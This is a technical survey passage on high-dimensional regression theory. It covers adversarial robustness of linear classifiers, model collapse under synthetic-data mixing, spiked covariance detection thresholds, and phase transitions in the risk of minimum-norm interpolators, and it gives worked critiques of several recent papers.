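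Ribeiro and colleagues interpret the rising threshold as a sign of robustness at new points, and they prove a bound that contains it. For an interpolator, however, the threshold cancels, and the bound reduces to the result that an attack of size δ raises the root of the expected squared error by at most δN. This already follows from the formula for adversarial risk. The size of the coefficients therefore still determines how much an attack increases the error at a new point, and the threshold describes the training problem.

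A mismatch between the training norm and the attack is still harmful. Ribeiro and Schön fitted the latent space model with 100 data points and inputs divided by √p, and tracked the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which a coordinate-wise adversary exploits. The sum kept growing with p under ridge regression, whatever the penalty, and under Euclidean adversarial training, unless δ was so large that all the coefficients were zero. It eventually fell towards zero under the lasso and coordinate-wise adversarial training, and the adversarial risk stopped growing.

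At very large p, the methods avoid unlimited damage by giving up the signal. When the largest input coordinate is shrinking and the sum of absolute coefficients tends to zero, the predictions tend to zero too. Giving up the signal is the right response to an adversary who can move every reading by many standard deviations.

### Changes that leave the true label alone

In the examples so far, the adversary changes the measurements while the response stays the same. If the adversary changes the hidden variables, the correct response may change too. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro, 2026) distinguishes these two cases in a classification version of the latent space model.

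The features are again x = Wz + u, but the analyst now observes only the sign of the true score θᵀz. A linear classifier predicts this sign using the sign of xᵀb. The adversary changes z to z + Δ before the features are measured, so they all move together by WΔ. Vilucchio and colleagues call the attack consistent if it flips the classifier's prediction but leaves the true score unchanged (θᵀΔ = 0).

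Suppose only the temperature of the first room in a building determines the label. A classifier fitted to limited data will also give some weight to thermometers in the other rooms. An adversary who heats or cools those rooms can flip the prediction without changing the correct label. If there is only one latent variable, no such attack exists, because every change to it changes the score.

A change Δ moves the classifier's score by Δᵀv, where v = Wᵀb holds the classifier's implied coefficients on the latent variables. Only the part of v perpendicular to θ, written v⊥, matters for a consistent attack. For Euclidean changes of size δ, such an attack exists at a given point exactly when

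δ‖v⊥‖ ≥ |xᵀb|.

Both sides vary with the fit. If the cosine of the angle between v and θ is 0.9, and the classifier's score contains little measurement noise, an adversary with δ = 0.5 can flip about 17 per cent of points. A change of 0.5 is small when there are many latent variables, because z typically has length √d. Unlike the adversary of Ribeiro and Schön, this one cannot use the noise directions, because changing z does not move the features along them.

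Vilucchio and colleagues compare three errors:

- The robust error is the share of points that the classifier gets wrong after the worst change of any kind.
- The consistent robust error allows only changes that preserve the true score.
- The consistent boundary error counts only points that the classifier first gets right and then gets wrong after a score-preserving change.

Since an adversary can always leave the input unchanged, the consistent robust error equals the ordinary classification error plus the consistent boundary error. Extra features can therefore move the classification and boundary errors in opposite directions.

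They derived exact limits for classifiers that use adversarial training with a ridge penalty, tuned both settings, and checked the curves against simulations with 500 latent variables. The robust error, consistent robust error and consistent boundary error all fell as the number of data points grew. As features were added over the plotted range of γ, the consistent robust error fell, and fell faster with more data, while the other two errors stayed nearly constant or rose slightly. Extra features thus removed more ordinary mistakes than they added vulnerable points. A two-layer ReLU network trained on data from the same model showed the same trends.

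Vilucchio and colleagues derive a reversal for much larger γ. In their expansion for logistic loss as p/n goes to infinity, the consistent robust error rises and the consistent boundary error falls. This happens because the correlation between the classifier's score and the true score shrinks towards zero, so ordinary classification error tends to one half and the classifier gets fewer points right before any attack.

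This reversal is hard to reconcile with the model they describe. After a change of units, their features have WᵀW = (p/d)I and noise of variance 1, which is the model of Hastie and colleagues with μ = 1. As p grows, a classifier with a fixed ridge penalty should therefore approach a penalised classifier on the latent variables, just as the interpolator approaches a ridge regression on them. The score of such a classifier stays positively correlated with the true score. The reversal may come from how the equations scale that correlation. The trends at moderate γ are better supported than the reversal because they appear in simulations as well as in the equations.

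### Training on a mixture of real and synthetic responses

A model that trains repeatedly on its own output can get worse each round, a problem known as model collapse. In *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2026, first circulated in September 2025), Garg, Bhattacharya and Sur study this problem in linear regression with more features than data points.

The training inputs X stay fixed. In each round the analyst collects fresh real responses and generates synthetic ones by adding noise of the same variance σ² to the predictions of the previous fit. The next fit uses a weighted average, with weight w on the real responses and 1 − w on the synthetic ones.

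For the minimum-norm interpolator, the long-run error follows from a short calculation. Fitting the previous fit's own predictions returns the same coefficients, so

β̂_t = wPβ + (1 − w)β̂_{t−1} + fitted noise,

where P again projects onto the span of the training inputs. The average of β̂_t converges to Pβ, as in an ordinary fit, so the bias does not change. Each round adds noise in proportion to w² + (1 − w)², and a share (1 − w)² of the earlier noise variance survives. The variance settles at the ordinary variance times

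c(w) = (w² + (1 − w)²)/(w(2 − w)).

The factor c(w), where w is the weight on real responses, is 1 when all the responses are real, 0.67 for an even mixture and 4.3 when w is 0.1. It goes to infinity as w approaches zero, which is model collapse. It is smallest when w² + w = 1, so the best weight is about 0.618, the reciprocal of the golden ratio, and c(w) there is also about 0.618. Garg and colleagues prove this for every covariance matrix whose eigenvalues lie between fixed positive bounds, so spikes of bounded size do not change the best weight.

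Synthetic responses help because the previous fit still contains information from earlier real responses. An analyst who could keep all the earlier real responses would do better to average them, which would reduce the noise variance to σ²/t after t rounds. Garg and colleagues consider cases where data retention rules, or changes in the data over time, make old responses unusable. The optimum also depends on the noise in the synthetic responses. Without that noise, the factor would be w/(2 − w), and a smaller weight on fresh data would always be better in the long run.

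For ridge regression, the best weight on real responses depends on the covariance matrix and the penalty. Garg and colleagues prove that this weight is unique and at least one half when the features are isotropic, when the coefficients have a random direction, and when the covariance matrix is spiked. In these cases, real responses should count at least as much as synthetic ones.

Their spiked case assumes a spiked covariance for x and independent response noise in every round, with no latent variables behind the features. The lack of latent variables matters when the analyst collects new responses for old inputs. In the latent space model, part of σ² comes from uncertainty about z. If the hidden variables of a data point stay the same, the error from this part is identical in every round, and averaging over rounds cannot reduce it. When σ_ξ is zero, the fresh real responses are exact copies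 of the old ones, so mixing in synthetic responses only adds noise and the best weight on real responses is 1. With response noise, the golden-ratio weight is still best if the synthetic noise has variance σ_ξ², but it reduces only the part of the variance that comes from ξ.

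## How strong the spike must be, 2025 and 2026

Garg and colleagues assume spikes of bounded size, as do many theorems about spiked covariance matrices. But in the latent space model, the spikes grow in proportion to the number of features. These assumptions lead to different conclusions about overparameterised fits, and a 2025 paper found that a stronger spike can make an exact fit to the training data catastrophic.

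### Two scalings with one name

Take a covariance matrix with a single spike,

Σ = I + s·uuᵀ,

where u is a vector of length 1. The features then have variance 1 + s along u and variance 1 in every other direction. In the classical spiked model, the number of spikes and their strengths s stay fixed while p and n grow. The latent space model has d spikes, each of strength s = μp/d.

If u gives every feature the same weight, each feature's signal-to-noise ratio is s/p. With s fixed, having ten times as many features makes each one a tenth as informative. The best single measurement of the hidden variable is the weighted sum uᵀx, which has signal variance s and noise variance 1 whatever p is. Extra features therefore add dimensions but no information about the hidden variable. In the latent space model, by contrast, the signal variance of the best measurement grows with p.

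A spike of fixed size also leaves the features almost uncorrelated. With s = 2 and 2,000 features, two features have a correlation of about 0.001. Wortsman, Gerace and colleagues (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory of Masked Self-Supervised Regression*, studied ridge regressions that predict each feature from all the others. With one spike of fixed size and many features, the error was about as large as if they had always predicted zero, even with unlimited data.

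### When a spike shows in the data

The analyst sees the sample covariance matrix, not Σ. When all the true eigenvalues are 1, the nonzero sample eigenvalues still spread from (1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)², or from 0.17 to 5.83 when γ = 2. A spike is visible only if it pushes a sample eigenvalue above this range.

*Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices* (Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, 2005) shows that this happens when the true eigenvalue exceeds 1 + √γ, which means the spike strength s must exceed √γ. Below this threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue has the same limiting distribution as it would for pure noise. The proof covers complex-valued normal data with at least as many data points as features. Baik and Silverstein knew of this work when they wrote *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models* (2004), which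 proves that the threshold is the same for other distributions and for every γ.

Above the threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue converges to (1 + s)(1 + γ/s), which exceeds the true eigenvalue, 1 + s, by more than γ. Baik and Silverstein simulated 1,000 data points with 2,000 normal features and true eigenvalues of 3 and 4. The formula predicts sample eigenvalues of 6 and 6.67, and the simulation gave 5.85 and 6.40.

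The direction is biased too. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013), in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*, give the cosine of the angle between the leading sample eigenvector and the true direction u. Its square converges to

(1 − γ/s²)/(1 + γ/s) for s > √γ,

and to zero for weaker spikes. They state the result for γ up to 1, but it also holds above 1. For γ = 2 the angle is 90 degrees up to s = 1.41, 77 degrees at s = 1.5, 60 degrees at s = 2 and 13 degrees at s = 40. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2026) describes this error in the eigenvectors as perhaps the least recognised of the distortions that high dimension causes.

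When s grows with p, the angle between the leading sample eigenvector and the true direction depends on the ratio γ/s. If the ratio tends to zero, the eigenvector converges to the true direction, according to *A General Framework For Consistency of Principal Component Analysis* (2012). If it tends to a positive constant, the angle converges to a fixed value, as *Surprising Asymptotic Conical Structure in Critical Sample Eigen-Directions* (2013) shows. If it grows without limit, the eigenvector becomes perpendicular to the true direction.

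In the latent space model, γ/s equals d/(μn), which does not depend on p. With 20 data points per latent variable and μ = 1, it is 0.05, and each leading sample eigenvector stays about 13 degrees away from the latent directions however many features the analyst adds. Predictions still improve with more features, because the part of the eigenvector outside the latent directions picks up only feature noise of variance 1 at a new point, while the variance of the signal picked up by the rest grows with p.

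### The risk with one spike

Li and Sonthalia (2026), in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*, derived the excess risk of the minimum-norm interpolator for one spike of any strength from a constant up to a multiple of p. Write b = uᵀβ for the component of the coefficients along the spike. For γ > 1 the excess risk is

σ²/(γ − 1) + (1 − 1/γ)·[‖β‖² + b²·s(γ² − 2γ − s)/(γ + s)²].

For γ < 1 it is σ²γ/(1 − γ), and the spike has no effect. The proof does not need normal features, but the distribution of the noise part of the feature matrix must stay the same under any rotation. Without response noise, the formula is the one Watanabe and colleagues use for two-layer linear networks.

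The case where β equals u and the response has no noise shows how the spike acts. The interpolator is then the projection of u onto the span of the training points. One spike does not change the effective penalty, which is γ − 1 as for isotropic features. The fit therefore retains a share (1 + s)/(γ + s) of u and loses the share

B = (γ − 1)/(γ + s).

Green and Romanov's formula for principal component regression, with all n components kept, then gives an excess risk of B + sB², where sB² is due to the additional variance along the spike.

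A stronger spike lowers the lost share B but makes each unit of loss more expensive. As long as s is small compared with γ, the lost share hardly changes and the cost grows in proportion to s. Once s is well above γ, the square of the lost share falls faster than the cost rises. Substituting B gives

excess risk = (1 − 1/γ)(1 + s)/(1 + s/γ)².

For γ = 10:

| Spike strength s | Signal variance | Excess risk | Excess risk as a share of the signal variance |
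|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.49 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 9 | 2.50 | 0.28 |
| 80 | 81 | 0.90 | 0.011 |
| 1,000 | 1,001 | 0.088 | 0.0001 |

The excess risk is highest at s = γ − 2, where it equals γ/4, and it returns to its starting value at s = γ(γ − 2).

This value is also Li and Sonthalia's threshold for beneficial alignment, meaning that the excess risk falls when β turns towards the spike without changing its length. The risk falls only when the factor that multiplies b² is negative, which requires the spike strength s to exceed γ(γ − 2). Any spike meets this condition if γ is at most 2, but s has to exceed 80 when γ = 10.

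### Does a stronger spike cause catastrophic overfitting?

Li and Sonthalia first let n and p grow at a fixed γ and then let γ grow. They call the overfitting benign if the excess risk tends to zero, tempered if it tends to a positive constant, and catastrophic if it tends to infinity. They fix the length of β and let s grow with γ at different rates. The table below gives their categories when β lies along the spike. Its last column divides the same excess risk by the signal variance 1 + s.

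| Spike strength s | Limit of the excess risk when β has length 1 | Li and Sonthalia's category | Limit as a share of the signal variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 + s | tempered | 1 |
| √γ | infinite | catastrophic | 1 |
| γ | infinite | catastrophic | 1/4 |
| γ^1.5 | infinite | catastrophic | 0 |
| γ² | 1 | tempered | 0 |
| γ³ | 0 | benign | 0 |

Their headline result is that a stronger spike can take the interpolator from tempered to catastrophic overfitting before the overfitting becomes benign. The result is correct for a coefficient vector of fixed length. But the signal variance, which is also the error of always predicting zero, grows with s too. Dividing by it leaves

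(1 − 1/γ)/(1 + s/γ)²,

which falls steadily as s increases, at every γ above 1. The interpolator never does worse than predicting zero in this setting, and a stronger spike always lets it recover a larger share of the signal. At s = γ^1.5, where the category is catastrophic, the share that it misses tends to zero.

The catastrophe therefore comes from a response whose variance grows without limit. Comparing errors as the variance grows can be sensible. If heating power depends on outdoor temperature in the same way every year, a year with more variable temperatures produces larger errors in kilowatts, even if the fit explains a larger share of the variation. But the comparison is wrong when an analyst adds features to predict one fixed response, because the variance of that response does not change.

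Other work on strong spikes measures error relative to the signal. *Risk of the Least Squares Minimum Norm Estimator* (Mahdaviyeh and Naulet, 2019) lets γ grow with n and assumes a few spikes with s/γ tending to infinity. It proves that the interpolator's risk becomes negligible compared with that of predicting zero, as long as β has a fixed fraction of its squared length along the spikes, and the noise and the largest spike do not grow too fast. A spike of strength γ^1.5 meets the paper's condition on s, although Li and Sonthalia classify it as catastrophic. Mahdaviyeh and Naulet's explanation is that when many features repeat the same information, p acts almost like the sample size.

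In the latent space model with 20 data points per latent variable and μ = 1, s is 20γ, which falls in the catastrophic range. With β held at length 1, the one-spike formula gives an excess risk of 0.05 at γ = 2, 0.41 at γ = 10 and 4.5 at γ = 100. But in the latent space model the coefficients shrink as p grows, and the signal variance stays below r². As shares of the signal variance, the same three errors are 0.0011, 0.0020 and 0.0022. The model's exact bias for r = 1 is slightly higher, at 0.0012 for γ = 2 and 0.0023 for γ = 10, because the latent directions use up a twentieth of the interpolator's degrees of freedom, while one spike uses almost none.

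Most of the loss at intermediate spike strengths is shrinkage, which a constant factor can undo. For γ = 100 and s = 50, the interpolator misses 44 per cent of the signal variance. Multiplying the fit by 2.8 reduces the loss to 3.7 per cent. With the best factor, the missing share is

(γ − 1)/(γ + 2s + s²).

It becomes small once s is well above √γ, the strength at which the spike becomes visible, whereas the plain interpolator's error becomes small only when s is well above γ. Freeman, who sets the signal variance to 1, proves a related result for p growing faster than n. He splits the data, fits an interpolator to each part, adds the interpolators up and scales the sum. Under suitable conditions, the error of the scaled sum vanishes, while that of the unscaled sum does not.

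### Alignment and visibility

Li and Sonthalia also conclude that alignment is not always an advantage. Their condition again holds the length of β fixed, so turning β towards the spike raises the signal variance from 1 to as much as 1 + s. If the signal variance is held fixed, the formula shows that excess risk falls as alignment increases, for any s and γ. For γ = 10 and s = 8, the interpolator misses 90 per cent of a signal perpendicular to the spike and 28 per cent of a signal along it.

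They compare their condition s > γ(γ − 2) with the detection threshold, which they place at s = (1 + √γ)². At that strength, the largest singular values of the spike and noise parts of the data matrix are equal. The classical threshold is lower, at s = √γ, because the spike adds to noise that is already there. Wortsman and colleagues also give √γ as the classical value, and found the same threshold for the matrix of coefficients their masked regressions learn.

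The correction moves the point where the two conditions cross. With (1 + √γ)² as the visibility threshold, they cross at γ ≈ 4.21. With √γ, they cross where √γ(γ − 2) = 1, at γ ≈ 2.62. Below this value, alignment can lower the risk at fixed length even when the spike is invisible. Above it, a spike can be visible while alignment still raises the risk. At γ = 3, Li and Sonthalia's account implies that spikes between 3 and 7.5 are helpful but invisible. All of these spikes are visible by the classical threshold, which is 1.73.

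The interpolator's risk changes smoothly through the detection threshold, s = √γ. There the fit retains a share 1/√γ of the spike direction, compared with 1/γ when there is no spike. For γ = 4, that is a half instead of a quarter. The interpolator can use a spike that an analyst cannot detect because it does not rely on any single sample eigenvector. Regression on the leading component alone would learn nothing at this strength.

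Visible spikes do not guarantee good predictions either. In the building with very noisy thermometers (μ = 0.001), the spikes become visible at about a million thermometers (γ = 2,500, s = 50), but the interpolator keeps only about 2 per cent of the signal however many thermometers there are.

### Responses that treat signal and noise differently

Write each feature vector as a spike part plus a noise part. So far the response has depended on their sum. Li and Sonthalia also study responses of the form

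y = a_S·βᵀ(spike part) + a_N·βᵀ(noise part) + ε,

with different weights a_S and a_N. They call this case misspecified because y is no longer a linear function of x plus independent noise. The latent space model belongs to this family, with a_N = 0.

When the data are normal, the rewriting that works for the latent space model works here too. The problem is equivalent to an ordinary regression with a different coefficient vector and with noise variance

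σ² + (a_S − a_N)²·b²·s/(1 + s).

Putting these into the formula for the ordinary case gives Li and Sonthalia's formula for the misspecified case. It also explains why they find that a mismatch between the weights produces a double descent peak even when σ² is zero. The mismatch acts as response noise, as uncertainty about z does in the latent space model.

They find that overfitting is never benign in the misspecified case, because they define excess risk as the total test error minus σ² alone. This excess risk includes the part of the response that no predictor based on x can explain. If β lies along a spike that grows faster than γ², the excess risk tends to (a_S − a_N)², which is exactly that part. The overfitting is then benign relative to the best possible predictor based on x.

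At fixed length, alignment lowers the risk only when a_S/a_N lies in a certain range, which for s = p runs from 1/γ to 2 − 1/γ. For s = γ the range is narrower, and it includes a ratio of 1/2 when γ is between 2 and about 8.3. The paper's text gives this ratio as 2, but its numbers and plot match 1/2. Li and Sonthalia call the upper limit surprising, since one might expect alignment to help more when the response depends more on the spike. The limit arises partly because a larger a_S also increases the variance of the response.

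They also let the weights differ between training and test data. If the weight on the spike part changes and s equals p, the excess risk tends to infinity at every γ, again because the signal grows. If the weight rises from 1 in training to 1.1 in testing and β lies along the spike, the resulting error is about 0.8 per cent of the signal variance in the test data.

### A peak with more data points than features

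Xinyue Li and Sonthalia had already obtained an unusual result for responses that depend only on the spike part in *Least Squares Regression Can Exhibit Under-Parameterized Double Descent* (2023). They studied ridge regression with one spike of strength p, which is the thermometer example with the room temperature itself as the response. When the feature noise has variance 1, their penalty on the sum of squared errors is mp, where m is a positive constant.

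When they fixed the number of features and varied the number of data points, the test error peaked at γ = 1/(1 + m), below the interpolation threshold. With 1,000 features and m = 1, the test error is highest at 2,000 data points. They attribute the shift to the penalty, which changes how the responses align with the singular vectors of the data. When they instead fixed the number of data points and used a large penalty, adding features produced a peak in the length of the coefficient vector but not in the test error.

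The exact formula for the total test error T gives the same peak location and also the peak's height. For m = 0.01, the peak is at γ = 0.99, where the error is about 5.5 times that of the best possible predictor. For m = 1, the error at the peak is only 1.21 times that of the best possible predictor. So the penalty that moves the peak well away from γ = 1 also nearly flattens it.

### Experiments with penalties and neural networks

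Li and Sonthalia added ridge penalties of several sizes in the case s = γ to see whether regularisation removes the catastrophic range. The excess risk still grew with γ for every penalty. A positive penalty is unlikely to help much here, because the unpenalised fit already shrinks the signal too much.

They also trained three-layer ReLU networks on 500 data points with 750 features, varying the angle between β and the spike for several values of a_S. According to the paper's text, alignment hurt at a_S = 0.1, helped at 1 and hurt again at 10. The linear theory with a_N = 1 predicts the same pattern, since alignment helps at γ = 1.5 when a_S is between 0.67 and 1.33. However, the plot captions describe alignment as helpful at 0.1, mixed at 1 and harmful at 4. The text and captions agree only that alignment hurts when a_S is large.

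The networks took 100 steps of gradient descent with a small step size, so they may not have fitted the training data exactly, as the theory requires. In a second experiment, Li and Sonthalia added an artificial spike to images of handwritten digits, trained for 1,000 steps and saw a similar dependence on the weights. The images were real, but the responses were still a noisy linear function of the spike and the pixels. These experiments therefore test whether the linear pattern carries over to a nonlinear fit, but not whether it holds for real responses.
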